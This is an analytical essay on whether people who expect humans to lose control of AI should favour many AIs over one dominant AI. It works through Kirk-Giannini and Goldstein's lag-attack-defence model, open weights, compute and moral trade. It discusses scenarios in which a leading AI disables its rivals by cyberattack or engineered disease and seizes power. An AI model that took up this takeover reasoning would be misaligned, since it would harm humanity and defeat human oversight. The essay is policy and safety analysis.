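# Favouring many AIs over one dominant AI when loss of control seems likely

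## The choice between one dominant AI and many

Most writing on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence is about how humans can stay in control of it. A smaller debate starts from the assumption that they probably won't. If AI systems end up running the world, it may still matter whether one system does or many do, and the people who build, fund and regulate AI have some influence over the outcome. They can keep the most capable systems in a few hands, or let capability spread to more companies, more countries and anyone with the right hardware. Some people who expect humans to lose control have wondered whether letting capability spread is the better choice.

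*Loss of control* means that almost all humans permanently lose the power to steer what happens. This includes extinction, but also a future in which humans live comfortably and decide nothing. The definition is the same whether humans lose that power to one AI or to many. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, argues that many AIs that compete and make deals with each other can leave humans as a whole without power just as one can. He therefore objects to picturing a single AI that comes to dominate the world. He compares us with chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single person or institution rules it. He thinks the human position becomes precarious once practically all of the most capable systems seek power in ways nobody intended and also drive most scientific and economic growth, even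 without a sudden leap by one system.

A *singleton* is a single decision-maker at the global level that no rival can overrule. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he says a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or many separate agents who had all come to hold the same basic values. In the debate about losing control, though, the word usually refers to one AI.

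The best-known account of how one AI could become dominant comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In it, an AI gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to disable all rivals. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) sets out the reasoning that a power with superintelligence and a sufficient lead would use that lead to form a singleton, and that an AI would do so more readily than a government because the considerations that restrain human organisations would affect it less. The paper also gives reasons for doubt, since an AI with an objective need not want power over the world, and one that does may not get it. If the leading AI can't disable the others, and humans control none of them, the result is a *multipolar takeover*, in which humans lose control to several AIs with different values, none of which dominates the others.

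### The argument in four steps

Call someone a *pessimist* who thinks loss of control very likely and does not expect an international halt to prevent it. Carlsmith wouldn't qualify. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10. A pessimist's figure is far higher, and a pessimist might reason like this:

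1. Humans will probably lose control of advanced AI.
2. What comes afterwards could be better or worse, depending on which AIs take over.
3. A future that many AIs share would probably be better than a future under one.
4. Diffusion makes it more likely that many AIs end up sharing power.

*Diffusion* is the spread of advanced AI capability to more developers, countries or users. One route is *open weights*, where a developer publishes a model's trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. If the four claims hold, the pessimist seems to have a reason to favour open weights, more competing laboratories and smaller gaps between them.

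Someone can accept all four and still reject that conclusion, because diffusion also puts dangerous tools into more hands and may raise the chance that humans lose control in the first place. The second effect matters to everyone except a strict fatalist, since diffusion could reduce even a one-in-five chance of humans staying in charge.

"Better" can also mean either better for the surviving humans, who might find a protector among several AIs or some room to live between them, or better because of what the AIs go on to do with the Earth and the space beyond it, whether or not any humans survive. For example, a long war among AIs might kill every human bystander and still lead to a more valuable future than a single AI with worthless goals would create.

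Bostrom gave arguments for both sides well before the present debate took shape. He argued that a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, could stop arms races, prevent a wasteful scramble for resources in space, and steer evolution away from outcomes that nobody wants. But if a singleton turns out bad, he wrote, "All the eggs are in one basket." In a world of several powers, a state that stagnates is overtaken by others, its people emigrate, and ideas arrive from better-run neighbours. None of this happens under a single bad ruler. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. Pessimists expect the ruler to be bad, so they give the most weight to the danger of having only one. But Bostrom was describing safeguards among human societies, and it is unclear whether anything like them would work among AIs.

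### The usual case for openness

A different, more familiar argument for openness is that many people with many AIs would keep the occasional bad actor in check, much as the decent majority of people does now. Sam Altman and Elon Musk made this argument around the time they helped found OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. OpenAI announced that it hoped AI would extend individual human wills and spread as widely and evenly as possible.

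Within days the blogger Scott Alexander answered with an essay, *Should AI Be Open?* He mainly worried that if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, whoever ran the published code first would win, and anyone who stopped to check whether they could control the system would lose to someone who didn't. He also complained that both sides kept asking who would use a superintelligence, as though it would obey whoever switched it on.

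Alexander and OpenAI both wanted humans to stay in power but disagreed about whether openness would help. The pessimist shares many of Alexander's fears but ends up with a policy closer to OpenAI's original one, because the warning that openness will forfeit control loses most of its force if control is going to fail anyway. Alexander's other premise still counts against openness. If a fast start decides everything, publishing the code still leads to one dominant AI, but one built by someone more careless.

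*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum essay that invites grant proposals for the non-profit Foresight Institute, is a more recent version of the hopeful case. It lists the risks of one organisation controlling the most advanced AI: permanent entrenchment of its values, stagnation, infighting that rewards the ruthless, a single point of failure, and a temptation for rival states to strike first. The essay instead proposes specialised AI services, AI agents that negotiate on behalf of particular people, and encrypted models whose outputs a human must unlock. It claims only that decentralised scenarios deserve more attention than they get, and nearly all its proposals depend on humans directing the AIs. A pessimist who expects humans to lose control can therefore use little of it. The worries about entrenched values and single points of failure still apply when AIs answer to nobody, but the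 proposals for negotiating agents and human-held decryption keys do not.

### Why a future under unaligned AI could be worth anything

An *aligned AI* is one whose goals fit human values well enough that humans would endorse how it uses power. The pessimist expects unaligned AIs to take over. If all such takeovers were equally worthless, it wouldn't matter whether one AI or many took over, and the argument would fail at its second step.

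In his 2018 post *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which AIs would be "good successors", meaning AIs we could be content to leave the world to even though nobody had aligned them with us. He distinguished this from whether an AI deserves moral concern for its own sake, since an AI might suffer and have a claim to decent treatment while wanting things that would make the universe dreadful. Christiano thought that people become optimistic about unaligned AIs too easily because they compare them with children. In a passage that Barnett (2024) quotes in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he suggested that corporations are an equally fair comparison, which would mean picturing an "automated PepsiCo" that spreads through the universe in pursuit of its own analogue of profit.

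He did think good successors were possible. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later forum post, recounts his thought experiment in which we simulate the Earth until evolution produces intelligent beings with their own society. Shortly before they reach our stage of development, we show them the real world and hand it over to them. Nobody has designed those beings to share our values, yet it isn't crazy to think that they might create a good future, perhaps better than some of the futures we would make for ourselves.

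Even so, Christiano strongly preferred aligned AI because it preserves option value. Humans who keep control can go on thinking and hand over later if they decide to, but they can't reverse a handover. This gives the pessimist a good reason to keep control for as long as possible, but no guidance about which AIs to hope for once control is lost. The pessimist's situation also differs greatly from the one Christiano imagines, in which humans inspect the candidate successors and choose, because the pessimist gets whichever AIs happen to win.

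Barnett goes further than Christiano. He starts from total utilitarianism, the view that the best future contains the greatest sum of wellbeing or satisfied preferences, no matter whose. On that view, it isn't obvious why human preferences should get special treatment. Aligned AI would be better than unaligned AI if it were more likely to be conscious or to want to fill the universe with conscious beings, but he doubts both. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a very primitive flatworm, so it could probably arise again without deliberate human effort. Aligned AI would also follow human preferences, and few humans are total utilitarians. Most would spend their share of resources on themselves and their families, and many would rather leave nature alone. Even unaligned AIs that learn from human writing would pick up human moral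 concepts, and they might be no less utilitarian than we are. He concludes that, by this standard, alignment work could be roughly neutral. He still values it, mainly because it would protect and benefit people alive now.

Critics of Barnett reply that someone who sets out to create excellent lives, and uses computing power for nothing else, should produce far more wellbeing than an economy does as a by-product. The important questions are then how many agents would choose to do this after long reflection, and which lives they would think worth creating. Some humans already want to do something like this, and they might buy the resources cheaply from people who care more about status or a nice piece of land. Nobody knows what AIs that had seized power would want, and training may have left them with odd and very specific goals. Two agents who both try to maximise good experience could disagree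 so much about what is good that each finds the other's efforts nearly worthless. Barnett answers that an AI which makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds as much wellbeing as one that creates another happy AI out of altruism.

The critics seem to be right about how humans and AIs compare. Barnett's answer would save his conclusion only if the selfish AIs were numerous or very good at being happy. But the pessimist's argument requires only that some AI-run futures are much better than others, which the critics' own reasoning suggests. If nearly all the value comes from agents who set out to produce it, a world in which one AI in twenty cares about good lives could be enormously better than a world in which none does. The strongest objection is *value fragility*, the claim that a future optimised hard for slightly different values is worth little by one's own.

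### Developers, running AIs and value systems

"Many AIs" can mean many developers, many running AIs or many independent value systems, and much confusion comes from switching between these meanings. *Independent value systems* are sets of AI goals that differ for unrelated reasons, so copies of one model count as one system. Three cases show how much these counts can differ.

| Situation | Developers | Running AIs | Independent value systems |
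|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory runs a million copies of its model | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| A thousand firms each run one unaltered copy of the same open-weight model | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Five laboratories each train a model on similar data with similar methods, and each runs a million copies | 5 | 5,000,000 | Somewhere from 1 to 5 |

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) is an example of how the word "many" can mislead. The paper argues that researchers, forecasters and benchmark makers picture AI as one system when they should be thinking about teams and institutions made up of AI agents. That may well be right about how AI will do its work, but it has little bearing on whether a pessimist should favour many AIs over one dominant AI, because every member of such a team could be a copy of the same model.

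AIs from separate developers can still have similar values. Carlsmith points out that the safety properties of different AI systems can be correlated even when their makers never coordinate, for instance because alignment turns out to be equally easy or equally hard for all of them. Laboratories that scrape the same internet and copy each other's training methods could produce AIs that go wrong in the same way. Under Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton, if all the powerful AIs converge on the same basic goals, they form one, however many of them there are.

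The pessimist's argument depends on the number of developers to prevent a single winner, and on the number of independent value systems to make a better future likelier. Extra developers may shorten the leader's head start, which is the main way diffusion could prevent a single winner. Open weights add many running AIs and users, but they add value systems only where users retrain a model heavily enough to change its values. A pessimist with a fixed budget might therefore do more by backing one laboratory with unusual methods than by helping to publish another copy of a familiar model. Few discussions of diffusion distinguish the number of AIs, users or developers from the number of value systems.

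### Who defends the argument

Hardly anyone defends all four steps together. The closest to a worked-out case is *The Polarity Problem*, a draft that the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein wrote for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. They ask how many superintelligences to expect and tentatively judge that several would be safer for humanity than one. All their recommendations favour several. They also hold that having more projects aiming at advanced AI shortens the *lag*, the time by which the second AI trails the first, which is one of the quantities in their lag-attack-defence model. Their model leaves out two hopes that a pessimist has already given up: that humans will decline to build power-seeking AI at all, and that they will reliably detect and disable it.

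However, they favour many AIs for the sake of human safety. Among many AIs, some might be aligned and advocate for us, and even if most weren't, humans might have some value as coalition partners, as small states do among large ones. They concede that persistent war among AIs could turn humans into collateral damage, and that a one-time gamble on a single AI might then be safer. They add that readers who think one AI is safer than many can reverse each recommendation. They don't argue that a world of wholly unaligned AIs would be worth more for its own sake if there were many of them. Christiano and Barnett come closer to this view, since both allow that unaligned AIs could build something of value, but neither recommends diffusion for that reason.

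The rest of the discussion is in blog posts and comment threads, which usually give the idea a few lines. Some suggest that AIs that reached superintelligence together would have to negotiate a settlement, which would include several sets of values instead of one strange one. Some who weigh both sides add that anyone who expects a single dominant AI to be bad has a reason to welcome a close race, even one they can't win, because a shorter lead gives the winner less time to disable the rest. Critics usually reply, with some impatience, that someone who feared a new empire's values would take their time over the first empire, not found a hundred rivals and hope that one turned out decent. That is hard to fault as advice to someone who has the time, but the pessimists' complaint is that nobody will be that patient.

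## What decides whether one AI dominates, and what diffusion can change

Diffusion can lead to many AIs sharing power only if it weakens whatever would let the first very capable AI disable the rest. Whether that AI's head start is long enough depends on how long an attack takes and how quickly rivals can protect themselves, so a month could be ample or too short.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put these times together in their lag-attack-defence model. It has two AIs, a leader and a follower, and four lengths of time:

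- *Takeoff time* (T) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it acts on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- The *lag* (L) is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- *Attack time* (A) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables an unprotected rival.
- *Defence time* (D) is how long it needs after takeoff to protect itself.

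Count the days from the start of the leader's takeoff. The leader can complete an attack on day T + A. The follower starts L days later, so it can't have a defence ready before day L + T + D. The leader therefore wins if T + A < L + T + D. Since T is on both sides, it drops out, and the condition becomes

A < L + D.

The length of takeoff, whether a week or a decade, makes no difference here if it is the same for both AIs. If the follower's takeoff is slower, perhaps because its developers gave up some capability to make it safer, the extra time adds to the lag.

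Both AIs survive only if the leader's attack takes longer than the lag and the follower's defence combined. The leader therefore wins if its attack is quicker than the defence, however short the lag. It also wins if its attack is quicker than the lag, however good the follower is at defending, because the attack arrives before the follower has finished its takeoff.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think that attacks will be quicker than defences. They point to cybersecurity, where the *offence-defence balance*, meaning how hard it is to attack compared with defending, seems to favour attackers when both sides spend little. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find one at random. The chance that the defender has patched the flaw the attacker found is only 1 in 100. The defender becomes safe only by finding practically all 100, but if both sides keep spending,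 it eventually will. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who describe how the balance can shift towards defence in this way. Two superintelligent AIs would presumably spend a great deal, so evidence from today's hackers may be a poor guide to them.

### What a shorter lag changes

These times can't be known exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each one a probability distribution. If all three are normally distributed, L + D − A is too, and the chance of a single winner is the chance that it is above zero.

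They work through two cases, and I read their figures as days. In the first, the lag (L) averages 60 with a standard deviation of 3, the attack (A) averages 6 with a deviation of 1, and the defence (D) averages 3 with a deviation of 1. The chance of a single winner is practically 1. In the second, the lag averages 15 and the attack 30, each with a deviation of 3, and the defence is unchanged. L + D − A then averages −12 with a standard deviation of about 4.4. Zero is about 2.75 deviations above that average, so the chance of a single winner is about 0.003.

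The contrast seems to show how much a short lag helps, but the attack time changed as well, from 6 days to 30. Filling in the two missing combinations with the same formula separates the effects:

| Attack time (defence time 3 days) | Chance of a single winner, lag 60 days | Chance of a single winner, lag 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | practically 1 | 0.003 |
| 6 days | practically 1 | 0.9998 |

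Halving the follower's lag makes a single winner much less likely if it brings the lag below A − D, the attack time minus the defence time, and otherwise has little effect. With a 30-day attack, cutting the lag from 60 days to 15 takes a single winner from near-certain to very unlikely. With a 6-day attack, the same cut changes almost nothing, and the lag would have to fall to about three days before the follower had an even chance.

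The results are this stark partly because the examples assume that we know the times to within a few days. If the combined standard deviation were 30 days instead of 4.4, the same cut with a 30-day attack would lower the chance of a single winner from about 86 per cent to 34 per cent. That is still a large effect, and closer to what someone who knows very little should expect.

### Whether the leader would attack

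In the basic model the leader attacks as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it choose. Write p for the leader's estimate of the chance that an attack would succeed. It attacks if

p × (value of victory) + (1 − p) × (value of a failed attack) > (value of leaving the follower alone).

They expect the leader to value victory far above the alternatives, because nobody could interfere with its plans afterwards, and to rate a failed attack only a little below peace. Suppose victory is worth 100 points, peace 20 and a failed attack 10. Attacking is the better choice once the chance of victory exceeds 10/90, or about 11 per cent. If failure is worth −60, because the survivors would stop trading with the attacker or strike back, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. If failure is no worse than peace, any chance of victory is enough. The follower almost always defends, because it loses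 everything if it is attacked while unprotected.

Letting the follower attack too changes little. Its lag plus the time it needs to attack would have to be shorter than the time the leader needs to build a defence (L + A < D), and the leader might attack first.

Doubt about who is ahead matters more. Suppose an AI knows that six months separate it from its only rival, but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. An attack takes a month and a defence takes a week. The AI would win easily if it is ahead and has no chance if it is behind, so it puts its chance of success at one half at most, compared with near certainty if it knew it was ahead. It also has to worry that the rival is about to attack. Both considerations favour building a defence.

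Extra rivals also make domination less likely. An AI trying to dominate has to divide its resources to beat all of them, and any of them might attack it. If it had a 90 per cent chance against each rival and the results were independent, it would have a 59 per cent chance of beating five and a 35 per cent chance of beating ten. But the results probably wouldn't be independent. Much of the remaining 10 per cent is likely to be doubt about whether this kind of attack works at all, and an attack that works on one rival may work on all ten. So the number of rivals matters mostly if they have different weaknesses, which is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend a varied population of AIs.

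They suspect that changing what AIs believe and value would be more feasible than directly changing the lag, attack time or defence time. This is awkward for the pessimist, because diffusion mainly affects those three times.

### Self-improvement and the size of a lead

Takeoff time does not affect the model's result because attacks either succeed or fail outright. In the model, a finished defence holds no matter how far ahead the attacker is, which is hard to believe.

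In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives an example in which the shape of takeoff matters. A project needs a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence, and a rival starts the same process six months later. The leader takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point at which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. It gets there three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that takeoff speed matters if the odds of a successful attack depend on relative capability.

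One formula they mention for such contests gives the leader a chance of C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ), where C₁ and C₂ are the resources that leader and follower put into the fight. Take m = 1, let C stand for capability, and suppose that both AIs double their capability at regular intervals. The lag then fixes how many doublings the leader is ahead:

| Time to double | Leader's chance, lag of four months | Leader's chance, lag of one month |
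|---|---|---|
| Four months | 67% | 54% |
| One month | 94% | 67% |
| One week | practically 100% | 95% |

If capability doubles every week, even a one-month lag leaves the leader about twenty times as capable as the follower. Diffusion makes a difference only if it cuts the lag to roughly one doubling time, here about a week.

How fast doublings would come depends first on the returns to self-improvement. If capability grows at a rate proportional to its current level, a leader with a fixed head start stays ahead by the same ratio. With stronger returns the ratio keeps rising, and with weaker returns it shrinks. For example, if the growth rate is proportional to the square root of capability, capability rises with the square of time. A leader four months ahead would then be 25 times as capable as a follower one month into its own takeoff, less than twice as capable after a year, and only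 17 per cent ahead after four years. Even with these weaker returns, the first few weeks are dangerous for the follower.

The evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests weak returns to AI self-improvement. Developers have to keep multiplying the resources they put into training to get the same further drop in prediction error, and training methods have improved steadily while spending and staff grew quickly. Neither finding comes from an AI that improves itself.

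The length of each improvement cycle matters as much. If an AI can improve only by training a successor, and that takes three to six months, a four-month lead leaves time for about one cycle. An AI that rewrites the software around its model, or learns as it works, might go through many cycles in that time, though nobody knows how far such gains would go. Chips, power stations and data centres also take months or years to build, and the leader has to wait for them like everyone else.

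If progress towards superintelligence is slow, a trailing AI has other ways to survive. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* raises the possibility that rivals make their own breakthroughs by accident, and that AIs just short of superintelligence can resist one that has reached it.

A leading AI might come to dominate without attacking its rivals. If it grew slightly faster than they did, it could eventually become far more powerful than them, unless they foresaw this and combined against it. It could also let them survive but stop them from launching anything into space. Distant settlements would probably be easy to defend once established, so an AI that controlled launches for long enough could end up with nearly everything beyond the Earth while its rivals survived at home. Under the lag-attack-defence model, this would be a multipolar outcome.

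### How long the leads are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, the company with the best released model changed four times between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI led for 103 days with GPT-5, Google for 23 days with Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI again for 70 days, and Google for 14 days with Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI then retook the lead in March with GPT-5.4 Pro.

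Some of these changes may be noise. GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro by scoring 153.7 to its 153.5, and the uncertainty range around each score spans about ten points. A company may also have a model working months before its release date. Still, the leading companies seem to be weeks or a few months apart, and none has stayed far in front.

Frequent changes of leader don't prevent a single winner, however. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay about rivalry between states, calls it implausible that several groups would each hold a decisive strategic advantage in turn without one of them using it to entrench itself. If that is right, a close race makes the winner harder to predict, but someone still wins once an attack becomes quick enough.

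Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used another method and got a similar result, calculating in June that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, although the best closed model was well ahead of both.

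These figures may understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, covers 17 benchmarks and measures how long open models took to match each score after a closed model first reached it. The gap is roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. Faults in how outside companies host open models could exaggerate the private figure, but the post's authors suspect that the gap on real work is larger still. In a contest for power, handling unfamiliar problems would matter more than scoring well on familiar ones, so the longer figure seems the better guide.

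It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The same post finds that it was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has widened since. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a paper from October, reports no visible tendency for closed models to increase their lead.

These lags limit how long an AI has to disable its rivals before they catch up. A cyberattack that sabotages a competitor's training run might take days or weeks. An engineered disease that incapacitates a competitor's staff might take weeks or months. Winning enough political influence to ban competing projects would probably take years. At today's lags, a fast cyberattack would succeed against both closed rivals and open models, and a political campaign would be too slow against both. An attack that takes two or three months could fail against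 a closed rival a few weeks behind but succeed against an open model four or more months behind.

Rivals with nuclear weapons also have a defence already in place, so they need no time to build one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, points out that a decisive military advantage would require undermining a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. An AI could perhaps disable every other AI quickly and still need much longer to make itself safe from governments.

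### More frontier developers

Extra developers shorten the lag by filling the gaps between those already in the race. Suppose several developers would each reach the critical capability at a random point within the same year. The expected gap between the first and the second is four months with two developers, two months with five, and one month with eleven. Each halving takes about twice as many developers, and all of them have to be serious contenders. A company that is sure to arrive two years after the others doesn't change the gap between first and second.

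Filling gaps also helps less if progress comes in jumps, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note. If one laboratory finds an idea that suddenly doubles what its models can do, ten competitors that were close behind may all fall far behind within a day.

Splitting a project differs in effect from adding one, because the parts have to share its hardware and staff. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, examines the reverse case, a merger of the leading Western projects. Pooling their hardware would speed up the merged project and might lengthen its lead over China, but bureaucracy could slow it down, and China might respond with a merger of its own. Forethought leans against a merger because it would concentrate power, but stresses that it is very uncertain. For the pessimist, an advantage of keeping the Western projects apart is that each is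 a rival the others would have to defeat.

More developers also mean more pressure to cut corners, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that adding projects might not make humans safer on balance. This problem is discussed below, with races.

### Published methods

Publishing a method shortens a follower's lag behind the leader if the leader already had the method and the follower didn't. If a follower publishes something the leader lacked, the lag stays the same or grows. A secretive leader can read everything its rivals publish and publish nothing itself, so openness among everyone except the leader could help the leader most.

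*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* points out that even a rival that watches the leader closely and knows of a better approach needs time to switch to it, and this delay may be long enough for the leader to establish its dominance.

Some of the best evidence that followers can catch up without matching the leader's spending comes from estimates of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. These are the figures that Epoch AI lists:

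| Model | Released | Weights | Training calculations (estimate) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | closed | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

About six and a half months after Grok 4 came out, Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored it with perhaps a hundredth of the training. Better methods must account for much of that, although the estimate of Grok 4's training is a guess and the index may favour developers who train with benchmarks in mind. Six months is quick by the standards of most industries, but it would be far too slow if AIs were improving themselves every few weeks, since a method would be out of date by the time it was published and others were using it.

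### Open weights

If the leader published its model's weights, everyone with enough hardware could catch up in the time it takes to download and install them. No other measure would do nearly as much to close the gap. But leaders rarely publish their best models, and existing open models come from developers who are already behind.

In the lag-attack-defence model, the lag between the leader and its nearest rival matters most. Several closed models currently sit between the leader and the best open model, so another open release as far behind as today's best one would not change that lag. It would add rivals, but they would be the furthest behind and the easiest to beat. A pessimist who wants to use open weights to prevent a single winner therefore needs a release from a developer at or very near the front.

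Theft could have the same effect as such a release. Whoever stole the leader's weights would have the leader's model with almost no lag. Forethought thinks a single merged project would be harder to steal from than several separate ones but would attract more determined thieves, and it leaves open which effect is larger.

Weaker open models could still help with defence. If banks, hospitals and governments can run capable models themselves, they can find and patch their own security flaws before any AI attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend this kind of head start, partly because the same patches would make it harder for an AI to overpower humans. The patching has to start early because, if an attack takes less time than the follower's lag behind the leader, even an instant defence is too late when the follower begins it only after its own takeoff.

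Open weights also create weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers who build on an open model inherit its flaws, including its vulnerability to inputs designed to make it misbehave, and that nobody can ensure users install a fix. A company that hosts a closed model can fix it for everyone at once. Attackers can also download open weights and study them for as long as they like.

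This matters more if most users choose the same model. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI research papers, finds that Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for nearly half of the open-weight models researchers chose, and Chinese models together for 60.5 per cent. Researchers aren't typical users, but if businesses made similar choices, a single flaw could expose a large share of the world's open systems, even if their values differed.

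Finally, open releases help the leader judge where it stands, which may be the least noticed way they benefit it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want each AI to be unsure of its rivals' strength and of its own position, because an unsure AI is more likely to defend than to attack. Anyone can test an open model, so a leader with a closed model could measure its open rivals exactly, while they could only guess how far ahead it was.

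### Computing power

Running many copies of a large model takes a lot of specialised hardware. If two AIs are equally capable but one has a hundred times the hardware, that one can run a hundred times as many copies, or run them faster, to search for flaws, design weapons or patch its own systems. Open weights therefore give much more power to people who already have the hardware than to everyone else.

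A few companies own much of that hardware. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that operate the largest data centres, has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, and that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. The companies that own the hardware decide whose models run when there isn't enough capacity for everyone.

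Cheaper models offset this somewhat. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about 10 dollars on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek's, so the same budget buys at least twenty times as many hours. But most people who run open models rent the hardware, often from the same large companies, and an AI that controlled a data centre could cut off its customers.

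Access to a closed model through its developer is even more fragile. Forethought expects that several competing projects would sell better AI to more people than a single project would, which would narrow the gap between the projects and the rest of the world. This helps while humans run the companies, but if the AI behind the service is the one trying to take over, its customers lose access when they need it.

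Making hardware scarcer for everyone can favour a multipolar outcome. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which the leader's attack takes 100 days, the follower is 51 days behind, and its defence takes 50 days, so the leader wins by one day. If scarcity makes attack and defence each take half as long again while the lag stays the same, the attack takes 150 days and the follower's defence is ready after 126. The numbers in this example favour the argument, since a slowdown of just over 2 per cent would have been enough. With a lag of 60 days, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, attack and defence would have to take about 2.2 times as long, and with a 6-day attack, 20 times as long. If the attack takes less time than the defence, no slowdown lets the follower defend in time.

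If everyone gets more hardware and the lag stays the same, attacks and defences both speed up and a single winner becomes more likely. Spreading access helps when it reduces the leader's share of hardware, because a leader with less hardware attacks more slowly and rivals with more hardware defend sooner. A chip subsidy for every start-up would do little to reduce that share if the leader kept buying chips at the same rate. A second or third developer with a data centre as large as the leader's, on its own power supply and under a different government, would help much more.

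## More AIs as more chances of good values

If diffusion works and several AIs end up sharing power, the pessimist still has to show that this is better than having one dominant AI. The simplest argument is that every extra AI with its own values is another chance that a powerful AI has good values.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask readers to imagine that each new advanced AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good ruler. If a large population of AIs survives, the law of large numbers makes it nearly certain that about a tenth of them are aligned. They think humans would be safer in the second case, because a tenth of the world's superintelligences would be on their side.

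Someone with *linear values* gains equally from every extra unit of resources, so they value a guaranteed tenth of all resources the same as a 10 per cent chance of getting everything. Aligned AIs hold 10 per cent of the resources on average whether there is one AI, five or a million, and adding AIs only makes that share more predictable. Its standard deviation is 30 percentage points with one AI, 13 with five and 3 with a hundred.

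Under *saturating values*, each extra unit of resources adds less value than the last. A person who mainly wants humans to survive and live well on Earth gets most of that from a tiny fraction of the universe. If value equals the square root of the share, a guaranteed 10 per cent share is worth 0.32, while a 10 per cent chance of everything is worth 0.10.

Having many AIs can also be worse than having one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write of a "critical mass" of aligned AIs, and if the aligned ones fall short of it, their small share of power might secure nothing of value. The table shows the expected value under four assumptions, with full control by aligned AIs worth 1. Each AI has an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned, and all hold equal power.

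| How value depends on the aligned share | 1 AI | 5 AIs | 10 AIs | 100 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to it | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Its square root | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 1 if it is at least a fifth, otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| 1 if it is at least half, otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.002 | practically 0 |

Suppose each AI has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned. If aligned AIs need half the power to achieve anything, a single AI is far better than many, because it would hold all the power if it were aligned. If they need a fifth, a handful of AIs is best and a large population is worst, because the aligned share of a large population will almost certainly stay close to a tenth.

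Which row applies depends partly on the offence-defence balance. An aligned AI with a small share can protect itself and some humans if defending is easy, but if attacking is easy, whoever holds the other nine-tenths can remove it at any time.

### The chance of at least one good actor

Sometimes a single good AI might be enough. If each AI has an independent chance p of having good values, the chance that a given one doesn't is 1 − p, and the chance that none of N does is (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one is therefore

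1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Chance that each AI has good values | 1 AI | 5 AIs | 10 AIs | 100 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 33% | 87% | 98% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 41% | 65% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1% |

When p is small, having five AIs makes it almost five times as likely that at least one has good values, but the absolute gain is small. Going from one AI to five adds 54 percentage points to that chance if p is a third, but only 4 points if p is 1 per cent. A pessimist who thinks that humans will lose control, but that training often leaves AIs with fairly decent values, therefore has much more to gain from several AIs than one who expects nearly every AI to want something worthless.

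### What one good AI could get by trading

One good AI among ten starts with at most a tenth of the resources. To bring about a good future, it needs the others to let it have more. The most hopeful account of how this could happen is *moral trade*, in which parties with different values each give up what matters less to them in exchange for what matters more.

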